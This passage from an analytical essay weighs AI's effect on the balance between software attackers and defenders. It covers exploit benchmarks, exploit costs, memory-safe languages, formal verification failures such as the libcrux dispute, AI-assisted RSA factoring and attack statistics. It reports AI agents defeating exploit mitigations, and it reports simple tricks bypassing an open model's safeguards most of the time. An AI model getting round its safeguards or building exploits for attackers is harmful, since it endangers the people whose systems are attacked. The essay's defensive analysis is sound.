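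Even these ratios may overstate the protection. Some of the exploits would probably have failed on a second attempt even without defenses, and the researchers did not retry the tasks that had failed the first time. Two hours was also too short for the strongest model, Mythos Preview, which was still producing new exploits well after that point in a test that allowed six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no further progress after 30 minutes.

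Agents got past address randomization by overwriting only the last part of an address, which is mostly predictable, and guessing the few remaining bits. They also used flaws other than the ones they were given. With the defenses off, Mythos Preview broke in 226 times, 69 of them through a different flaw, often a more powerful one nearby. Fixing a single flaw does little to stop such an agent when the surrounding code contains others.

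A second test, ExploitBench, covers 41 patched flaws in V8 and keeps the inner sandbox, address randomization and stack canaries on from the start, according to Epoch AI. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while no other model in the same setup did so with any of them. The test also gave the models the patch for each flaw, which made the task easier by showing where the mistake was. A success was equivalent to taking over one browser tab, so an attacker would still have had to get past the outer sandbox.

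By October, a stronger model could get through complete sets of defenses. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built over a few months. One took over Linux machines without any action by the user, and another needed one click in Chrome. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the exploits escaped Chrome's sandbox and that the model also extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone.

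Attackers cannot use that model, but they can download GLM-5.3, which also builds complete exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders too.

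### What an exploit costs to make and to buy

Exploits for phones and browsers were already very expensive before AI could develop them. In *Security Technology Arms Race 2021*, Dowd (2021) describes the work as research director of a company that develops and sells exploits. One new employee searched Chrome for six months without finding a bug, then found four in two weeks. The first exploit took two months to develop, and the others took a week each. Defenses that block a known technique force attackers to repeat the slow initial work. Such defenses had made about half of the bugs Dowd himself found in the preceding years unusable, and he concluded that most players could no longer afford to take part.

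Dowd considers sandboxing the main reason for the increase, since each barrier forces the attacker to find another flaw and write another exploit. Development costs add up, so three exploits that cost $100,000 each make a $300,000 chain. Keeping the chain working gets harder more quickly than the cost rises. If each exploit has a 70% chance of surviving a year of software updates, the chance that all three survive is only 34%. Dowd therefore calls stockpiling largely a myth. RAND's finding that flaws often stay secret for years is compatible with this, because an update can break an exploit without fixing the flaw it uses.

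He expected these trends to give defenders the advantage. The AI tests are evidence against part of that forecast, because an agent can now do for hundreds or thousands of dollars what took a specialist weeks. But the tests start from a known flaw and exclude most of the cost of finding one and keeping the exploit working.

Market prices would in principle cover all three costs. It is unclear whether exploit buyers have paid less since AI discovery spread in 2026, and a lower price would not prove that attacking had become cheaper. Suppose a $1 million exploit used to last a year, and AI cuts its price to $300,000 but also helps defenders find and fix the flaw within three months. A year of access then takes four exploits and costs $1.2 million. Prices also depend on how many governments are buying and whether the seller promises exclusivity.

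Bug bounties are weaker evidence, because the software maker sets the reward and decides which reports earn it. Curl and Mozilla changed their rewards in 2026 in response to a flood of reports, not to what attackers were paying. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, describes sending 95 reports to Google's program for Android and its own devices, almost all with a working demonstration, and receiving $250 in total. Google had closed eight as duplicates or as harmless, but Li-Yates later found fixes for them in its released software. This is one side of a dispute, and others may have reported the same flaws first. Even so, the $250 is a poor measure of what an attacker would have had to spend to find the flaws.

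### Fewer flaws or more barriers

A defender can add barriers or reduce the number of flaws in each one. The logarithmic formula, b × log₂(1 + A/D), allows a comparison, because it gives the expected number of flaws in a barrier that only the attacker has. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent chance events, the attacker has at least one such flaw with probability

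1 − e^(−b × log₂(1 + A/D))

An attacker facing three independent barriers needs a flaw in each, so the chance of getting through is the probability of finding a flaw in one barrier, cubed. The table again starts from the illustrative value b = 0.75. The middle row shows the effect of removing 70% of the flaws, roughly the share of Android vulnerabilities that were once memory errors.

| Flaws in each barrier | One barrier, equal spending | Three barriers, equal spending | One barrier, attacker spends 100 times as much | Three barriers, attacker spends 100 times as much |
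|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.75 | 53% | 15% | 99% | 98% |
| 70% fewer (b = 0.225) | 20% | 0.8% | 78% | 47% |
| 90% fewer (b = 0.075) | 7% | 0.04% | 39% | 6% |

Adding weak barriers works well against an attacker who spends as much as the defender, but hardly at all against one who spends far more. At equal spending, about four weak barriers (b = 0.75) give the same protection as one barrier with 90% fewer flaws. If the attacker spends a hundred times as much, it takes about 137 weak barriers, because that attacker is almost certain to get through each one and adding another barely lowers the chance of a break-in. Adding barriers with few flaws helps even against this attacker, cutting the chance of a break-in from 39% to 6%.

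The middle row also shows that eliminating every memory error would still leave the rich attacker with a 47% chance of getting past three barriers, if the remaining flaws were just as useful. They may be less useful, because memory errors often give an attacker unusually wide control.

The calculation assumes that both sides spend the full amounts A and D on every barrier, and that no single flaw gets through more than one. The second assumption can fail, for example when two barriers rely on the same kernel. The model also treats all barriers alike, but a well-designed sandbox can have a low b because it contains little code.

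### Who has paid for hardening

The work of hardening software depends mainly on how much code there is and how often it changes. Google limited this work by focusing on new and actively developed code instead of rewriting everything. For new code, Rust even seems to save work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review, and that Google has to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, but many of the developers write both languages.

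Google has replaced some old code as well. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, now uses Rust to read PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. These components process data from untrusted sources, so attackers can easily reach any flaw in them. Vander Stoep does not give the cost of the rewrites.

Google and Apple paid for the work in these examples, and anyone who uses their products benefits. A small clinic gets Chrome's safer code through a free update, but it has to buy devices with recent processors to get Apple's memory tagging. If the clinic depends on an old C program from a small supplier, somebody has to pay separately to have that program rewritten. Turning off unused features costs much less, and the clinic's own staff may be able to do it.

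### Logic errors and what else remains

None of these measures stops an intruder who logs in with a stolen password or finds a database accidentally left open to the internet, because neither requires an exploit. A sandbox or a network rule may still limit how far the intruder gets.

Safe languages also leave most logic errors in place. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as using memory correctly, from rules specific to one program, such as letting each voter vote only once. Rust enforces many of the universal rules, but its compiler cannot infer that nobody should vote twice. Dowd predicted in 2021 that attackers would turn from memory errors to logic flaws. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) reports that the spread of languages like Rust is shifting attention to logic bugs.

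Logic errors are hard to find automatically because they usually make a program give a wrong answer instead of crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find them and concludes that the simplest work best. The test used 21 known bugs from four software libraries, including eight from image-png, which is written in Rust. Claude Mythos 5 had three attempts at each bug with each method. In one version of the test it saw only the code, and in the other the researchers also told it the rule that the code broke. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the faulty and corrected versions behaved differently (Pogorelec, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026).

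| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model tries to prove informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out which inputs lead to which behavior | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

Knowing the rule nearly doubled the success rate of code review and made the informal proofs succeed every time. This could favor defenders without requiring them to outspend anyone, because a program's developers know what it is supposed to do, while an attacker often has to guess. But the developers would have to write the rules down, and many exist only as assumptions in the code. The advantage may also shrink as models get better at inferring the rules. Reviewing only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found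 one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The exact rates may not carry over to other software, because the sample was small and all the bugs were already public.

In separate tests, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and the Linux component that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. Bugs in the last two are especially worrying because other software relies on them to reject dangerous code.

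## Formally verified software and cryptography: what proofs stop and what they assume

In Anthropic's test, the model found nearly all of the logic bugs once it was given the rule that the code broke. Formal verification starts from such a rule. Developers state it mathematically, and a computer checks a proof that no input can make the program break it. A larger budget doesn't help an attacker break that rule as long as the proof's assumptions hold, so attackers have to look for a false assumption or a flaw that the rule doesn't cover.

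### A proof of a bounds check

Suppose a server copies each incoming message into a block of memory with 64 places, numbered 0 to 63. The sender states the message's length, n.

```
if n > 64: reject the message
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that the program writes only to places 0 to 63, for every message and every whole number n from 0 upwards. Testing every case is infeasible, because there are 256⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible 64-byte messages.

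The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 64, and the proof takes three steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because i is 0 and the program has rejected any n above 64.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps it true. The program enters the loop only if i < n, so after it adds 1, i is still at most n.
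3. The invariant implies the specification. Inside the loop, i is less than n and n is at most 64, so i is at most 63.

A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows by fixed rules of logic. If the programmer had typed 65 instead of 64, the third step would fail because i could reach 64, and that failure would lead the programmer to the mistake. The method also works for much larger programs because, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out, a short invariant can cover a huge or even infinite number of states.

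This specification covers only writes to memory. If a sender transmits three bytes but claims to have sent 60, the loop also copies 57 bytes of whatever lies next to the message in memory. The proof is still correct, but the server might later send those bytes back to a stranger. The OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed was a mistake of this kind.

AI models are well suited to writing proofs because the task doesn't require them to be reliable. Suppose 1% of a model's proofs are correct. If a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones, a formula in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* implies that only 48% of the accepted proofs are correct. A sound proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so people can use the ones it accepts without reading them.

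### Why the attacker's budget stops mattering

In the sampling formula from the fuzzing experiments, an attacker who makes A tries finds a given flaw with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴬ. If a proof has ruled the flaw out, p is zero, so the attacker's chance is zero for any value of A. The defender's necessary spending D(A) for that kind of flaw is therefore fixed at the cost of the proof. The defender has to pay part of that cost again whenever the code changes.

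Suppose there is a 2% chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false. A rich attacker is more likely than a poor one to find a false assumption, but its chance of succeeding that way can never exceed 2%. By contrast, a hundredfold spending advantage made success almost certain against the ordinary program in the earlier example.

### What a proof takes on trust

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. It has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to Böhme (2024) in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, who uses it to show how a specification can be incomplete. In 2013, a team proved that the kernel keeps one program's secrets from another. Spectre, an attack that appeared four years later, exploits the way processors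 guess which instructions come next and run them early. The guesses slightly change how long later operations take, and an attacker can work out secrets from the timing. The proof was still valid, but its specification did not cover timing.

People can also misread a correct specification. Böhme says that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to give two lectures on it.

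A proof about source code also relies on the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with its own proof that the translation preserves what the program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. But even a correct translation can weaken security. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory after using it. A compiler may remove that step because nothing reads the memory afterwards, so the program's results are the same without it. The password then stays in memory, where an attacker could find it.

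Proving properties of the finished binary, the file the processor runs, removes the need to trust the compiler. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes what his company believes is the first published proof of this kind for an entire ordinary Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. Other projects started with simpler instruction sets, such as RISC-V, because x86 is harder to model.

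A proof about a binary still assumes that the hardware behaves like its mathematical model. In the RowHammer attack, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip changes bits in the next row, an effect that ordinary models of programs leave out. The proof checker might also contain a mistake. Checkers are small compared with the proofs they check, but they run on an ordinary operating system and processor.

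Attackers can work through these assumptions one by one. Böhme cites Bognar and colleagues, who examined two processor designs with proofs that they isolate protected programs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, including that two components use keys of the same size, and found a successful attack through each.

### Attempts to break verified systems

DARPA tested verified software against professional attackers in its HACMS program, which began in 2012. One target was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer around seL4, which separated the critical functions from a less trusted part that ran the camera. Hartnett (2016) reports in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* that before the rebuild, attackers could have taken over the aircraft about as easily as they could break into home Wi-Fi. After it, attackers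 who had six weeks and started with access to the less trusted part could not get out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

Most of Little Bird's software was not formally verified. The engineers put their effort into a small core that limited the damage from flaws elsewhere, so attackers gained little from breaking the camera software. The test is limited evidence, since it covers one team's failure over six weeks, and people did the searching rather than AI agents. The proof makes the result more convincing because it explains why the team failed.

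Random testing allows a direct comparison between verified and unverified code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer, that compiler was probably at fault. Over three years, they reported more than 325 compiler bugs. In about six processor-years of testing, they found no case in which the verified part of the CompCert compiler produced wrong code. They did find bugs in the unverified part that reads the source code, and they found that CompCert's model of one processor lacked a limit on the size of a number in certain instructions. According to Böhme, Kang and colleagues later showed that another of CompCert's assumptions was false and could lead to a program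 that computed the wrong result.

*Keel* (2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind. Keel is a verified Linux kernel component that checks proofs that small programs are safe to run. The researchers fed about 64 million altered proofs to Keel and to an unverified checker called BCF. Keel never crashed, froze or misused memory. Fuzzing found five of the numbered bugs in BCF, including two that no other method had found. The test consisted of four half-hour campaigns with four parallel workers each, or eight worker-hours in total.

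Verified programs do fail where they meet unverified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across many machines. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers to users. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, one of which did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Two were in the verification tools, which in one case treated a prover crash as a successful proof. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols the proofs covered.

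*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar result from 2026. Its author fuzzed a version of zlib, a compression library, that came with a proof in the language Lean. After 105.8 million runs, the fuzzer had found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unverified code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof did not cover the runtime, but anyone running the program was exposed to the overflow.

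### The dispute over libcrux

A recent dispute about verified code concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. In late 2025, libcrux silently gave wrong results on certain platforms. Symbolic Software (2026) complained that Cryspen had fixed this without public disclosure, and in February it submitted fixes for further faults in Cryspen's libraries. One fault was a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the software would reuse numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker forge messages.

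Cryspen replied with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. It attributed two of the faults to unverified code and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software then examined the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers, and described three faults:

- The specification used the wrong number for rounding. To round a division by N, a program adds N/2 before dividing. The specification instead always added 1,664, which is right only for a different formula. In one setting, zero became 832 instead of staying zero.
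- The specification for encryption left out a conversion step, so it added numbers in two incompatible representations.
- A proof contained the false claim that numbers ranging from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit.

The running code was correct at all three points, so these mistakes did not directly help an attacker. But correct code cannot satisfy a wrong specification, and a sound checker would have rejected the false claim. According to Symbolic Software, the mistakes lasted because Cryspen's default settings made the tool accept these parts without checking them, and no automated test turned on the full check. Cryspen's documentation still listed the part with the false claim as fully verified.

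Symbolic Software also exaggerates slightly when it writes that the rounding rule disagrees with the standard on every input. For one of the five settings it lists, where the divisor is 2,048, the two rules agree on about 69% of inputs, but the specification still describes the wrong function.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) of Symbolic Software counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real failures in the messaging app Signal's quantum-resistant encryption. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Cryspen's statement was therefore defensible for the code that users run, but not for the proofs. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Cryspen had issued its own security notices by late March, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. Cryspen's co-founder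 told The Register that the company "did not do great with these advisories".

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi also examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the language of the proofs. Kobeissi found differences between the original code and the translation, so a proof about the translation may not hold for the original.

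| System | What failed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 on Little Bird | Nothing in six weeks | None |
| seL4's secrecy proof | Spectre revealed secrets through timing | Specification and an assumption about hardware |
| CompCert | Bugs in reading source code | Unverified part |
| CompCert | Incomplete model of a processor, and a false assumption | Assumption |
| Three distributed systems | 16 bugs | 11 unverified part, 3 specification, 2 proof tools |
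| Verified zlib in Lean | Overflow in the Lean runtime | Unverified part |
| Cryspen's libraries | 13 vulnerabilities | 9 unverified part, 3 specification, 1 proof |

Unverified code accounts for 20 of the 29 faults in the distributed systems and Cryspen's libraries. As expected from the mathematics, no attacker or tester in the table's cases broke a property that a completed, machine-checked proof covered while all the proof's assumptions held. But the faults show how often these conditions fail in practice, and a buyer who sees only the word "verified" cannot tell what they are.

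### What a proof cost in 2009 and in 2026

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that proving the kernel correct took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team expected a similar kernel to take six. At the original rate of 435 lines per person-year, proving the 30 million lines of Linux correct would take almost 70,000 person-years.

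Changes also took a lot of work. One large new feature took several person-months to design and write, then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Verification could not have kept up with a project that adds features as fast as a web browser does.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, using tools developed with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them were in Google's OSS-Fuzz, so each already had at least one harness, the small test program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the library. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes the method, OSS-Verify, which also uses the harness as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. The proof shows that no permitted input can make the harness fail.

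For each of the project's 239 harnesses, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An assertion is a check that programmers put into the code. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original, so their proofs cover that property as well.

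The proofs apply to binaries for RISC-V processors that run a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time, and contain all the library code they need. They say nothing about the following:

- library functions that the harness never calls, or calls only in a limited way;
- programs that use the library from several threads at once;
- versions compiled for the x86 and ARM processors in most computers and phones;
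- wrong answers that no assertion checks for;
- secrets that leak through timing, or hardware that does not behave like its model.

Someone who links one of the libraries into an x86 web server therefore gets no formal guarantee for that server. The server should still be safer if it uses the repaired version, because the proofs required fixes to source code that the server also uses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

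An AI model now writes the proofs, but they are no shorter than before. They average about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, compared with 23 lines of proof for each line of C in seL4. *Pre-QED* says that the proofs need essentially no manual review, provided that people trust the harness, the models of the processor and Linux, and the checker. It also says that further work must reduce the token cost of writing proofs, and suggests reusing proofs for code that several libraries share.

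Comparing seL4's 20 person-years with the cost of one of these proofs would exaggerate the progress. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, whereas most of the 123 libraries have a proof only that certain test programs do not fail. The project that produced these library proofs also proved stronger properties in two cases. Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format, and it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches Python's written rules. When the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the usual one, the results matched 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET. A written version of a language's rules can therefore differ slightly from the software that everyone uses.

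Other figures for the labor involved are hard to compare. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual work, but for translating material between proof languages, not for proving properties of C libraries. The blockchain developer Category needed four person-weeks in July 2025 for one proof about a model of its software, according to its *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. That is still a lot of expert time, but the company's verification work also exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when searching the code.

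As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 write formal models of one of the company's software packages, which led to 16 fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but point out that fixing them doesn't make the package correct. If an AI model writes a specification based on a misreading of the code, it can prove a property that nobody needs. A person who knows what the software is for still has to check the specification, and automating the proof doesn't reduce that work.

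Some old software can't be formally verified for a different reason. To prove anything about a program, researchers need a mathematical definition of what each expression in its language means. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives COBOL, a 1959 language still in wide use, as an example that may lack both this definition and the necessary tools.

### Cryptography: a few more bits for the defender

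Cryptography is the clearest case of a defense that takes far less computation than the attack against it. A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. If the best available attack is to try every key, finding a k-bit key takes an average of 2ᵏ⁻¹ attempts. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender.

An attacker who can test a trillion keys a second needs about ten hours on average to find a 56-bit key, the standard length in the 1970s. A billion such attackers would need more than five billion years to find a 128-bit key. AES, the most widely used cipher, comes in 128-bit and 256-bit versions. The 256-bit version processes each block of data in 14 rounds instead of 10, so the defender does about 40% more work, while an attacker trying keys one by one has to do 2¹²⁸ times as much.

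D(A) rises at most with the logarithm of A. If attackers spend a thousand times as much, ten extra key bits cancel the increase. Of the three possible relations between budgets, this is formally a spending race, but the extra bits are so cheap that the defender can add them all in advance. No plausible budget is enough to search 2²⁵⁶ keys, so choosing a 256-bit key once is in practice a fixed cost.

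With a cipher, the defender chooses how large the attacker's search must be and doesn't have to do any of the searching. Defenders have no such advantage in the search for software flaws, because each further flaw costs both sides more to find.

Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, gives defenders a smaller advantage. RSA, the best-known public-key system, is safe only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. The best published method for finding them on ordinary computers is much faster than trying every possible factor. By the usual rough formula for its running time, a key near the size of the largest factored so far needs about 25 more bits to double the attacker's work, while a cipher that can be broken only by trying every key needs one.

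The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. Weis concluded that many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

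These records came from better engineering and plentiful hardware, so longer keys still work as a defense. By the same rough formula, breaking an 896-bit key takes about seven times as much work as breaking an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. Organizations that still use 1,024-bit keys need to replace them, but those that moved to 2,048 bits years ago have lost almost none of their safety margin.

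A better mathematical method is a different kind of threat. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break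 2,048-bit RSA (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...*, 2026).

Only a small group of people can yet judge how much easier these weaknesses make an attack. But a mathematical advance can help an attacker more than extra computing power. If someone found a method that reduced the work of breaking a 128-bit cipher from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴ steps, the attacker's computing costs would fall by a factor of about 18 billion billion. No growth in computing budgets comes close to that. A defender could restore the margin with a longer key if the work still grew exponentially with key length, but would otherwise need a different cipher.

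Such a discovery is possible because cryptographic proofs usually depend on an unproved assumption. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard on an ordinary computer, and a known method would make it easy on a large enough quantum computer. Every estimate of how long a key will last should therefore say that it assumes the best known attacks.

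Replacing a weak algorithm also takes longer than patching a flaw, because both ends of each connection have to support the new algorithm. The replacement protects only future messages, so an attacker who recorded encrypted traffic years ago can decrypt it once a method becomes available.

Even a sound algorithm needs correct code. Böhme gives the example of SHA-3, a standard function for making digital fingerprints of data. Its most widely used implementation contained a buffer overflow that let attackers get around its security and even run their own code, without new mathematics or a large computing budget. Software verification and cryptography therefore depend on each other. The mathematics can put a direct attack on the cipher beyond any realistic computing budget, and a proof about the code can rule out an easier attack through a bug.

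### Can a guarantee about a real system be final?

Böhme names nine obstacles to reliable statements about security, in three groups. First, people may not know which properties matter, or may define them badly. Second, they may reason about a model that differs from the real system. Third, they have to trust other people's tools, balance security against speed and cost, and judge systems that nobody has yet had a reason to attack. He concludes that people should assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws.

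Böhme compares a security guarantee to a scientific theory, which can survive many tests and still fail the next one. After proving a program secure, a team should therefore try to break the real system. If an attack works, the team should find out whether the program, the specification, an assumption or the proof tool was at fault, fix it, and redo the proof. For Spectre, this would mean adding a rule about timing to seL4's specification. Böhme doubts that one such rule would be enough, because processors have many other optimizations that depend on secret data, and future processors will have more.

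In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, a company that builds verified systems, responds to Mozilla's wave of Firefox fixes in April and asks what happens when AI finds hundreds more bugs. If security is a contest between models that find vulnerabilities, Galois expects defenders to lose, on the familiar argument that attackers need only one flaw. It argues that proving the critical parts of software correct would end that contest for whole classes of flaws. Galois admits that proofs used to cost too much and that the tools are still fragmented, but argues that AI can now do the most difficult and time-consuming work.

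Galois goes too far when it calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need". A new feature needs a new proof, and libcrux needed corrections to the specification itself. But Böhme's objection does not mean that defenders who use verified software are back in the full spending race. He counts seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems ever built. Spectre also affected unverified operating systems on the same processors, so seL4 was no worse off.

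In practice, people disagree about how hard the remaining weak points are to find, and for whom. Fonseca and colleagues found that the false assumptions in the three systems they studied concerned only a small part of the code that the proofs relied on. They built a testing tool for that part that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A defender with a list of assumptions can therefore search them with little effort, but a program without a proof has no such list.

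If the unverified parts and the assumptions together contain 1% as many flaws at each level of difficulty as the whole program did before verification, the logarithmic formula gives the same result as for hardening that removes 99% of flaws. A poor defender could then hold out against a far richer attacker. Verification would help a program like Firefox much less if it covered only a few components and attackers could reach their goal through the rest.

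## Attack records and the position of organizations with little money

Patches, safer languages and proofs protect only the machines that run the improved software, and many organizations keep running old versions for months or years. Records of real attacks are the best evidence of whether attackers with AI have begun to exploit that delay. These records changed little up to the summer of 2026, but reports from the autumn describe a sharp rise in attacks.

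### Little change until the summer

Lbath and colleagues, who work at NIST and two universities, took their sample of repair times from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to release a fix. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the latest quarter, the highest in the series, but that figure is based on only 28 fixes. No AI system is credited in any of the sampled cases. The sample can therefore show whether AI reports have delayed other repairs, but not how quickly makers fix the flaws that AI finds. Google fixed AI-found flaws in Chrome in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general in 2026.

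The study also measured how soon attacks follow once a flaw's CVE record is published. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws for which it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of publication, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code did not appear earlier either. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have coped with more flaws at the same pace, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues capture.

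*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) used VulnCheck's broader catalogue, which gained 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, as in 2024 and 2025. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. These figures are good evidence that the rise in published flaws had not yet produced a similar rise in exploited ones, though they offer little evidence about flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

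On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no rise in attacks had matched the record rate of patching. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used software designed for authorized security tests, which directs AI agents through a break-in. They combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The NCSC saw faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks, but did not see attackers exploit any new kind of weakness.

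Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. At the October rate, a full month would bring about 1,600, at least eight times the monthly number in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the count does not show how many.

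### Why the figures disagree

Attackers were already exploiting flaws sooner before AI discovery spread. Kutscher (2026), of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers in 2025 first used a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out. The average had been 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Most of the fall came before AI systems could find flaws in real software, since the average was already down to five days after the patch by 2023. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

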